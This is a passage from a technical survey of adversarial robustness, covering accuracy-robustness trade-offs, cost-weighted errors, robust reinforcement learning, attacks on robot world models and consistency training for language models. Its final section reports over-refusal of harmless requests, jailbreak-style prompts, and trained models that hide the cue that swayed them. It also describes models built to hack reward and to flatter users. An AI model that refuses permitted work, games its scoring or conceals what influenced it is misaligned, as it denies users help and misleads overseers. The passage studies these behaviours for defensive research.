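| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3 points |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0 points |
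| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1 points |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds about 18 points of accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 2.4 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights.

Zhang and colleagues compared larger networks with the published network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained on the perturbed loss alone. That network correctly classified 87.30% of clean pictures and 47.04% of attacked ones. TRADES reached 84.92% and 56.61% with a weight of 6. With a weight of 1, it was more accurate than the published network on both clean and attacked pictures, at 88.64% and 49.14%.

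Closer comparisons have not reproduced the lead of nearly 10 points. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 with TRADES and with the perturbed loss alone, using the same training attack and keeping the best version from each run. TRADES scored 49.14% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.39% for the perturbed loss alone, and was a point less accurate on clean pictures. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that robust accuracy tends to decline late in training, so testing the model from the end of a run underestimates how much robustness its method can achieve.

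### The case for a trade-off

Experience supports the view that robustness costs accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Pictures and limit | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Average loss against a matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 points |
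| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 points |

Only two robust models beat their matched counterparts, each by 0.4 points. About half the matches are approximate, but the average loss is still 4 to 14 points when only exact matches are used. The most recent models do better. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer scores 95.76% on clean pictures, almost the same as the 96.0% of a standard ordinary network, though the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%.

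Such figures describe what developers have achieved so far. The stronger claim, that no method could avoid losing accuracy, rests on constructed problems like the alternating strips of Zhang and colleagues, where a classifier that always gives the same answer has a lower robust error than the perfectly accurate one. In that problem, a very low TRADES weight leads to the accurate classifier and a very high weight leads to the constant one.

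### Perturbations that keep the true label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that these constructions depend on a bad definition. In the strips, the accurate classifier is right to change its answer, because the true label changes too. They therefore compare the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, such as a person, and count a perturbation only if

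$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(x') = g(x), \qquad f(x') \neq g(x).$$

A perturbation counts as adversarial if the model is right on the clean input, the correct answer stays the same, and the model's answer changes. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which the attacker can find such a perturbation.

If the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, the trade-off disappears. A model that always agrees with the reference then has the lowest possible clean error and an adversarial risk of zero, which is also the lowest possible. Any model that disagrees with the reference on a noticeable share of inputs has a higher clean error (ties aside) and cannot have a lower adversarial risk. The most accurate classifier therefore minimises the clean error plus any multiple of the adversarial risk.

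Suggala and colleagues prove the same result for the logistic loss, provided that the probability of each label is at least a fixed distance from one half. This assumption excludes the coin-toss labels that the counterexample relies on, so a convex loss can succeed here.

Under the usual definition, which counts every perturbation in the allowed set, the result holds only if there is a margin, meaning that the most accurate classifier gives the same answer throughout the allowed set of practically every input. Without a margin, a large enough weight on robustness always leads to a less accurate classifier.

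Suggala and colleagues illustrate this with two squares with sides of length 2, set 2 apart. Points in the right-hand square have a 70% probability of being positive, and points in the left-hand square have a 30% probability. The most accurate rule divides the plane halfway between the squares and has a clean error of 30%. Each square is 1 away from the dividing line, so an attacker with a limit below 1 cannot move any point across it. When they trained linear classifiers on 100,000 points, the clean error stayed at 30% up to a limit of 1. Beyond that it could rise, but only when robustness had a large weight.

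With a limit of 1.5, the attacker can push a quarter of the points across the line, so the accurate rule has a robust error of $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 47.5\%$. This is still better than a constant answer, which has a robust error of 50%. With a limit of 2, the attacker can push half the points across, and the accurate rule's robust error rises to 65%, making it worse than the constant answer.

Whether real pictures have a margin is an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues cite a study with human viewers suggesting that CIFAR-10 has no margin at a limit of about 25/255, but they leave open whether it has one at the usual 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that some pictures attacked at 8/255 no longer looked like their labelled class, which suggests that the margin fails for a minority of pictures. The rest of the lost accuracy needs another explanation.

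The new definition is hard to use in training because the attacker's search requires the correct answer at every perturbed input. Suggala and colleagues propose using a well-trained "teacher" network as the reference. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) similarly uses an accurate ordinary model as the reference in a version of TRADES. On extra unlabelled inputs, this version takes the ordinary model's predictions as labels and penalises the gap between the new model's perturbed prediction and the ordinary model's clean one.

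### Why accuracy alone does not give robustness

Suggala and colleagues give several reasons why robust training is still needed even if the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Developers never reach the most accurate classifier, and one that comes close can still be fragile. The researchers construct a linear model whose clean error is within 2 points of the best possible, but which has tiny weights on many irrelevant inputs. An attacker who changes all of these inputs slightly can overturn more than 95% of the predictions.

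Several classifiers can also be equally accurate on clean data but differ in robustness. If some inputs are always zero in the data, their weights don't affect clean predictions, so training leaves those weights at their random starting values. An attacker can still exploit them, because the effects of small changes to many inputs add up. Suggala and colleagues prove that ordinary training can in this way produce a classifier with the lowest possible clean error and an adversarial risk of at least 95%. The developer therefore needs a training loss that distinguishes such a classifier from an equally accurate robust one.

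### Comparing the probabilities at the same point

Pang and colleagues locate the problem in the surrogate instead. In most image problems a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, so it is reasonable to require the predicted label to stay the same. But training with cross-entropy or KL divergence goes further, because it pushes all the probabilities to stay the same, even where the true ones change. They propose the self-consistent robust error, which compares the model with the truth at the perturbed input:

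$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \,|\, x')\,\|\,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $p(\cdot\,|\,x')$ is the true list of class probabilities at $x'$. The usual surrogate has $p(\cdot\,|\,x)$ in its place.

For example, suppose an allowed perturbation can turn either of two equally common inputs into the other, and their true probabilities of class 1 are 0.90 and 0.70. One model predicts these probabilities exactly, while another predicts 0.80 for both.

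| Measure | Reports 0.90 and 0.70 | Reports 0.80 twice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual robust loss, KL | 0.135 | 0.032 |
| Self-consistent robust error, KL | 0 | 0.037 |
| Share of inputs where the more probable label can be lost | 0 | 0 |

The usual loss is four times as high for the exactly correct model. No label changes in either case, so the pressure towards flat probabilities does not reduce the 0-1 error. If the correct label is constant within each allowed set, the 0-1 version of the self-consistent error equals the ordinary robust error, and Pang and colleagues keep the standard tests.

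Nobody knows the true probabilities at $x'$, so a developer cannot minimise the new error directly. Pang and colleagues bound it using the usual one. If $D$ is a true distance, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, then

$$\big|\,\text{usual error} - C\,\big| \;\leq\; \text{self-consistent error} \;\leq\; \text{usual error} + C,$$

where both errors use $D$ in place of KL divergence, and $C$ is the average, over clean inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the allowed set. The upper limit means that reducing a large usual error also helps with the self-consistent one. The lower limit means that it is possible to go too far. Once the usual error falls below $C$, the self-consistent error has a floor that rises again, and at a usual error of zero it equals $C$.

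In the example, $C$ is 0.20 in total variation. The exact model has a usual error of 0.20 and a self-consistent error of 0, and the flat model has an error of 0.10 on both measures. In a one-dimensional simulation with $C$ at about 0.12, the self-consistent error began to rise when the usual error passed that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why robust accuracy declines late in training, but they do not call the explanation conclusive.

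### What happened when they changed the loss

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the bounds do not directly apply to it. Pang and colleagues therefore tried other losses in ordinary adversarial training. The table gives the best result among three learning rates (training step sizes), measured under a ten-step attack.

| Loss in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
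|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| Square root of Jensen-Shannon | 68.5% | 46.5% |
| Euclidean distance | 78.0% | 52.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| KL | 82.7% | 53.0% |
| Squared error | 80.6% | 54.6% |

The losses in the upper three rows are true distances, and they trained badly. Pang and colleagues attribute this to how slowly distances grow with the size of the error. Squaring the Euclidean distance fixed the problem, and a modified version of the theorem still covers the squared loss. But the experiments support squared error more than the theory that led to it, since the losses that fit the theory most closely had the poorest results.

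The main test ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on ResNet-18 and averaged the results over five runs. "Clipped" means the developer caps the loss values at a set threshold during training.

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed loss alone | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Perturbed loss alone | Clipped squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
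| TRADES | Clipped squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |

Switching the loss in TRADES to squared error raised accuracy by 2.3 points on clean images and 0.4 points under attack. The clean gain is many times the variation between runs, but the gain under attack is only slightly larger than it. The squared-error runs also used a different learning rate, so the gains may not come from the loss alone.

A larger network trained with a million computer-generated pictures had previously scored 85.97% on clean pictures and 60.73% under attack. Squared error with a weight of 3 gave 88.61% and 61.04%, after half as many passes through the data. With a weight of 6, squared error averaged only 86.64% on clean pictures. Much of the gain on clean pictures therefore came with the lower weight.

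A trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack remained. Raising the weight from 2 to 4 increased accuracy under attack from 60.1% to 61.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Raising it further to 6 reduced both. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when data are limited. Their definition removes it only in the limit, where the model can learn the true probabilities everywhere.

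### More recent losses

Newer work mostly adjusts the same components. DALE, a method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), combines a KL-based robust loss with cross-entropy on clean inputs. One of its CIFAR-10 networks exceeded 85% accuracy on clean images and 50% under attack, better on both measures than any other method in the comparison. Raising DALE's trade-off parameter from 0.1 to 1.1 still lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, as with the weight in TRADES.

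*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) changes the search for training perturbations to maximise the sum of the cross-entropy against the true label and the KL divergence from the clean prediction. The aim is to find perturbations that both cause mistakes and shift the whole predicted distribution.

AI systems have also begun to design such losses. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well they can improve machine-learning methods, Qwen 3.6 Plus extended TRADES by adding the cross-entropy on perturbed inputs and giving more weight to examples on which the model being trained did badly. Of the losses designed by five AI models, Qwen's was the best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the worst on handwritten digits. Losses may therefore rank differently on different image datasets.

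The loss is also only one influence on the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network trained with IKL, a modified KL loss, in ninth place on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and fourth for CIFAR-100. The networks it lists in first and fifth place on CIFAR-10 are both much larger. A fair comparison of losses would need networks of the same size trained on the same data, as in the ResNet-18 tests.

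### Which conclusions depend on the definition

The two squares show how much of the dispute is about definitions. The table below gives the scores of the accurate rule and of a rule that always answers "positive", with an attacker's limit of 2. The bottom two rows treat the more probable label at each point as the true one.

| Measure | Accurate rule | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 30% | 50% |
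| Predictions the attacker can change | 50% | 0% |
| Robust error, against the clean input's label | 65% | 50% |
| Wrong about the perturbed input itself | 0% | 75% |
| Changed although the true label stays the same | 0% | 0% |

A developer has to give up accuracy here to minimise the prediction gap or the robust error, but not to minimise either of the bottom two measures. Whether robustness and accuracy conflict therefore depends on which reasonable definition of robustness is used. If the true label is constant within every allowed set, the best achievable accuracy and robustness do not conflict under any of these definitions, because the attacker cannot move an input across the accurate rule's decision boundary.

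Ordinary training is fragile under every definition. When a perturbation satisfies all three conditions of Suggala and colleagues, the classifier changes its prediction, contradicts the clean input's label and misclassifies the perturbed input. Their examples of accurate classifiers with an adversarial risk above 95% therefore have at least as high a risk under the other definitions.

The accuracy that current robust models lose also does not depend on the definition, because clean accuracy involves no attacker. The definition affects only how much of that accuracy must be lost. The guarantees for surrogate losses depend on the loss, the data distribution and even how a score of exactly zero is treated, so a low worst-case cross-entropy does not by itself show that few predictions can change.

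## When equal gaps do unequal damage

A count of changed predictions measures harm only if every change is equally bad. For example, if a bank uses a model to read handwritten digits on cheques, a forger gains by making the model read a larger amount. For this case, *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) suggests a cost equal to the square of the difference when the model reads a digit as a larger one, and zero when it reads a digit as a smaller one.

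| Digit on the cheque | Digit read after the attack | 0-1 gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 64 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If $C_{jk}$ is the cost of changing class $j$ to class $k$, the worst cost-weighted gap is

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} C_{f(x),\, f(x')}.$$

Zhang and Evans use the true class in place of $f(x)$. Their "robust cost" adds up the costs of all the changes that a certificate cannot rule out for an input, then averages these sums over inputs. This can overstate the damage. If an attacker could turn a 1 into either an 8 or a 9, the sum would include 49 + 64 = 113, even though the attacker can only make one of those changes at a time.

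Penalties like these also violate the triangle inequality. The penalty for changing a 1 to a 9 is 64, but the total for changing it to a 5 and then to a 9 is only 16 + 16 = 32. The earlier limit on a stand-in's error therefore doesn't apply to them.

Zhang and Evans train a network for particular costs by adding a penalty for each costly change in prediction that the certificate cannot rule out. They tested this on handwritten digits, with perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages are the share of relevant digits for which the certificate could not rule out a costly change.

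| Changes that matter | Ordinary robust training | Cost-weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| Even digit read as any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |

The method helps most when only a few changes matter. With the forger's costs, the average robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947, and the clean error barely changed. But the networks were small. The penalty also ignores changes with zero cost, so a developer who misjudges what attackers want may fail to protect against harmful changes.

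Some changes do no damage because they reduce an error. Suppose the cheque shows a 1, the model misreads the clean image as a 9, and a perturbation changes the reading to a 2. The 0-1 gap is 1, but the cost against the true digit falls from 64 to 1. The cost-weighted gap doesn't reflect this saving either, because it assigns zero cost to a change from 9 to 2. Only an evaluator who knows the true digit can calculate the change in cost, $C_{c(x),f(x')} - C_{c(x),f(x)}$, which here is −63.

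### Decisions made in sequence

A robot or a game-playing program makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situations it faces later. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains such an agent to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's policy $\pi(\cdot|s)$ assigns a probability to each action in state $s$. An attacker changes the agent's observation from $s$ to some $\hat{s}$ in $B(s)$, but the true state is still $s$.

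Let $V(s)$ be the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ without an attacker, and $\tilde{V}(s)$ the total under the worst attacker. Both totals discount a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, prove that

$$\max_s \big\{V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big\} \;\leq\; 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \; \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \text{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big),$$

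where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in a single step. The loss of reward is therefore at most a constant times the largest prediction gap in total variation.

The constant is usually very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, it is 19,802. The discounted total always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation is below about 1% in every state.

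To see why it is so loose, let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy without further attacks. The exact loss from an attack is

$$V(s_0) - \tilde{V}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_a \big(\pi(a|s_t) - \pi(a|\hat{s}_t)\big)\, Q(s_t, a)\right],$$

where the average is over the states $s_t$ that the agent visits under attack. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a related result, which ties the difference in reward between two policies to the states they visit and how much better each action is than the policy's average.

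When probabilities shift, an average changes by at most the total variation times the range of the values. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses this fact for a similar bound. Each step therefore lowers expected future reward by at most the total variation in that state times the difference between the highest and lowest values of $Q$. Suppose an attack on a self-driving car shifts the probabilities of its actions by 0.10 in total variation. The shift lowers expected future reward by at most 0.001 on an empty road, where the best and worst actions differ by 0.01 in future reward, but it can lower it by 5 beside a barrier, where they differ by 50.

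The general bound must cover the case where the worst state and the largest difference between actions occur at every step. If the actions never differ by more than 0.5 and the total variation never exceeds 0.10, the attack's total damage is at most $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 = 5$, compared with 1,980 under the general bound.

An attack that changes the agent's actions as much as possible may therefore do less damage than one that changes a few important actions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the worst attacker as the one that leaves the agent with the lowest reward, regardless of how much the actions change. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines both the largest total variation and the loss of reward for each state, so an evaluator can compare them directly.

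In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing under attack, because the attacker can make it choose the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random is the counterpart of a constant classifier, which is useless, but it does better here because it has a gap of zero and still earns some reward. Penalising differences between an agent's behaviour on true and perturbed observations made agents much more robust on a range of games and control tasks, even though the bound that motivated the penalty is very loose. The penalty used KL divergence for agents that sample their actions from a probability distribution, and other losses for other types of agent.

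Later work bounds the reward itself. The agent adds random noise to each observation, as in randomised smoothing. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes how to bound the probability that the total reward exceeds each possible level, then combine these bounds into one on the average reward. Suppose a robot with noise of 0.5 completes its task in 80% of runs. If the attacker's changes over the whole run have a combined Euclidean length of at most 0.14, the robot still succeeds in at least 71.3% of runs, the same figure as for a smoothed classifier. Spread evenly over 100 steps, that limit allows a change of only 0.014 per step.

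Even the average reward can hide damage. Suppose an agent normally earns 100. One attack lowers this to 99 every time, and another lowers it to 0 once in a hundred runs. Both reduce the average by 1. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify the utility

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big],$$

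where $X$ is the total reward and a negative $\beta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. With $\beta = -0.05$, the first attack lowers the utility by 1 and the second by 18. Li and colleagues found that training an agent to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed minimum, especially against larger perturbations. Too much risk aversion lowered it again, because the agents became overly cautious.

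### Corrupted forecasts and finished tasks

Some robots use a world model, which predicts the near future from the current camera image. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) perturbed the image to corrupt this forecast, then checked whether simulated robots could still finish their tasks. They measured the corruption with a prediction gap, 1 minus the cosine similarity between the forecasts from the clean and perturbed images.

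The attack barely affected one robot, LingBot-VA. At a perturbation limit of 0.8, the attack caused a corruption of 0.47, compared with 0.11 for random noise, but the robot's success rate fell only from 97.8% to 96.6%. The robot keeps receiving new images as it moves, so it can correct its mistakes. At limits between 0.8 and 1.2, random noise corrupted the forecasts less than a single perturbation designed to corrupt them for many different images, but the noise reduced success to zero while the perturbation left it at 83% to 100%.

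The measured harm also depended on how the forecast was judged. A check based on cosine similarity rejected every attacked forecast at a limit of 0.2, partly because the attack was designed to reduce that similarity. A separate classifier, which identified the robot's task from the forecast, was wrong in only 12% of cases.

Chen and colleagues expected more damage to a planner that forecasts the results of several candidate actions and picks the best. For a second robot, LaDi-WM, an attack with a limit of only 0.01 reduced the number of successful runs from 11 out of 20 to 1, while 14 succeeded under random noise of the same size. Chen and colleagues then used a limit of 0.06 to test where the damage came from.

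| Where the planner used the attacked image | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11 |
| Only to score the candidate actions | 12 |
| Only to carry out the chosen action | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

Success didn't fall when only the scoring used the attacked image, which suggests that corrupted forecasts didn't lead the planner to choose bad actions. The step that carries out the action uses both the image and a forecast, and the test can't separate their effects. The experiment shows that a small perturbation can ruin a task, but not that the corrupted forecast was the cause. It also covers only one task, and the two robots differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

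### Gaps between texts

A language model's answers are harder to compare than labels. "Avoid combining these drugs" and "Do not take the two medicines together" share no words but give the same advice. Deleting "not" from the second answer reverses the advice.

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. At each position, an evaluator can calculate the KL divergence between the distributions for the clean and altered prompts, then add up these divergences along an answer the model gives to the clean prompt. The average of this sum over such answers is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole answers. This measure doesn't distinguish a change of wording from any other change, as an invented model with three possible answers shows.

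| | "Avoid combining these drugs" | "Do not take the two medicines together" | "They are safe together" | KL from clean, all wordings | Total variation, advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Altered prompt A | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Altered prompt B | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Prompt A changes the style of the answers, and prompt B makes dangerous advice 21 times as likely. Yet the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions is eight times as high for A. Grouping the answers by the advice they give before computing the divergence fixes this.

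Measures of similarity in meaning are meant to do the grouping automatically. A common method uses another model to convert each answer into a vector, then calculates the cosine similarity between the vectors. This handles paraphrases well, but two answers about the same drugs can get similar vectors even when one contradicts the other. If the answer leads to an action, it is safer to compare the actions, such as which option the model picked or whether it refused a request. However, this misses changes in the answer that don't affect the action, such as a missing warning.

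The direction of the change matters too. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) insert a cue for a wrong answer into multiple-choice questions. They count switches towards that answer separately from switches away from it. If a model switched towards the cued answer on half the questions and away from it on the other half, the total switch rate would be 100%, but the share of answers matching the cue would be the same with and without the cue.

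Some switches have nothing to do with the cue, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model picks the wrong option 20% of the time with or without the cue, exactly one of two independent answers will pick it on $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of questions. An evaluator should also compare pairs of answers to the same clean prompt.

### Training a language model to ignore the alteration

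Consistency training teaches a language model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the clean one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested two loss functions for this. The altered prompts included either a user's wrong opinion about a question or text meant to get the model to comply with a harmful request.

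The output loss uses the model's answer to the clean prompt as the target for the altered one. Minimising the cross-entropy on these answers is the same, apart from a constant, as minimising the KL divergence from the original model's clean answers to the new model's answers to the altered prompt. The activation loss, which does not use the answers, is the squared distance between the model's internal activations on the two prompts, measured over the text they share at the end.

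| | Before training | Activation loss | Output loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B** | | | |
| Does not adopt the user's wrong answer | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Complies with altered harmful requests | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Does not adopt the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Complies with altered harmful requests | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

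The losses worked about equally well against wrong opinions, but the output loss worked far better against harmful requests. It also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in one test set. Another model judged whether each answer complied or refused. Irpan and colleagues checked a sample of difficult cases by hand and agreed with 91% of its judgements about harmful answers and 79% of its judgements about refusals of harmless requests.

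On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, training on either loss raised resistance to wrong opinions from 62% to 73–74%. But training on the output loss increased the gap between the activations, and training on the activation loss hardly lowered the output loss. An evaluator who tracked only the activations would have concluded that training on the output loss was making the model worse.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two more internal losses in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* and found that the best loss depends on the problem. Internal losses worked well against wrong opinions, but the output loss worked better when the fault developed over a whole answer or conversation, such as the distressed-sounding replies that some models give after repeated rejection. Training Gemma 3 27B against these replies cut their average severity from 4.5 to 0.5 on a ten-point scale, but raised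 the model's compliance with altered harmful requests from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to stay calm and keep helping. Training with the output loss on harmful requests left compliance at 51% in the same comparison. The large improvement that Irpan and colleagues reported for a model of the same family and size may therefore depend on details of the training or test.

The output loss penalises every departure from the clean answer, including any mention of the misleading cue. Imran and colleagues found that models trained with this loss mentioned the cue less often even when the cue had changed their answer, which makes the influence harder for a person to notice. Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model picks the answer that the cue suggests.

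Suppose a model picks that answer in 40% of its responses with the cue and 5% without it. Rate matching gives each response that picks it a reward of $-(0.40 - 0.05)(1 - 0.40) = -0.21$, and each other response $+0.14$. The explanation in the response does not affect the reward. On types of cue absent from training, rate matching reduced switches towards the wrong answer as much as the output loss did for one model, and reduced them more for the other. It also mostly preserved mentions of the cue, but needed 128 sampled responses for each version of every training question.

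All these methods treat the clean answer as the standard, so they can preserve or strengthen a fault already in it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In models that exploited flaws in how their work was scored, the activation loss reduced the behaviour by 55 percentage points and the output loss by 49. In models that confirmed users' wrong sums, the same losses increased the behaviour by 19 and 10 points, although the effect of the output loss varied too much between runs to be clear. These models often agreed with users too readily even on clean prompts, so training them to be consistent spread the fault. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on those the model already refused in their clean form.
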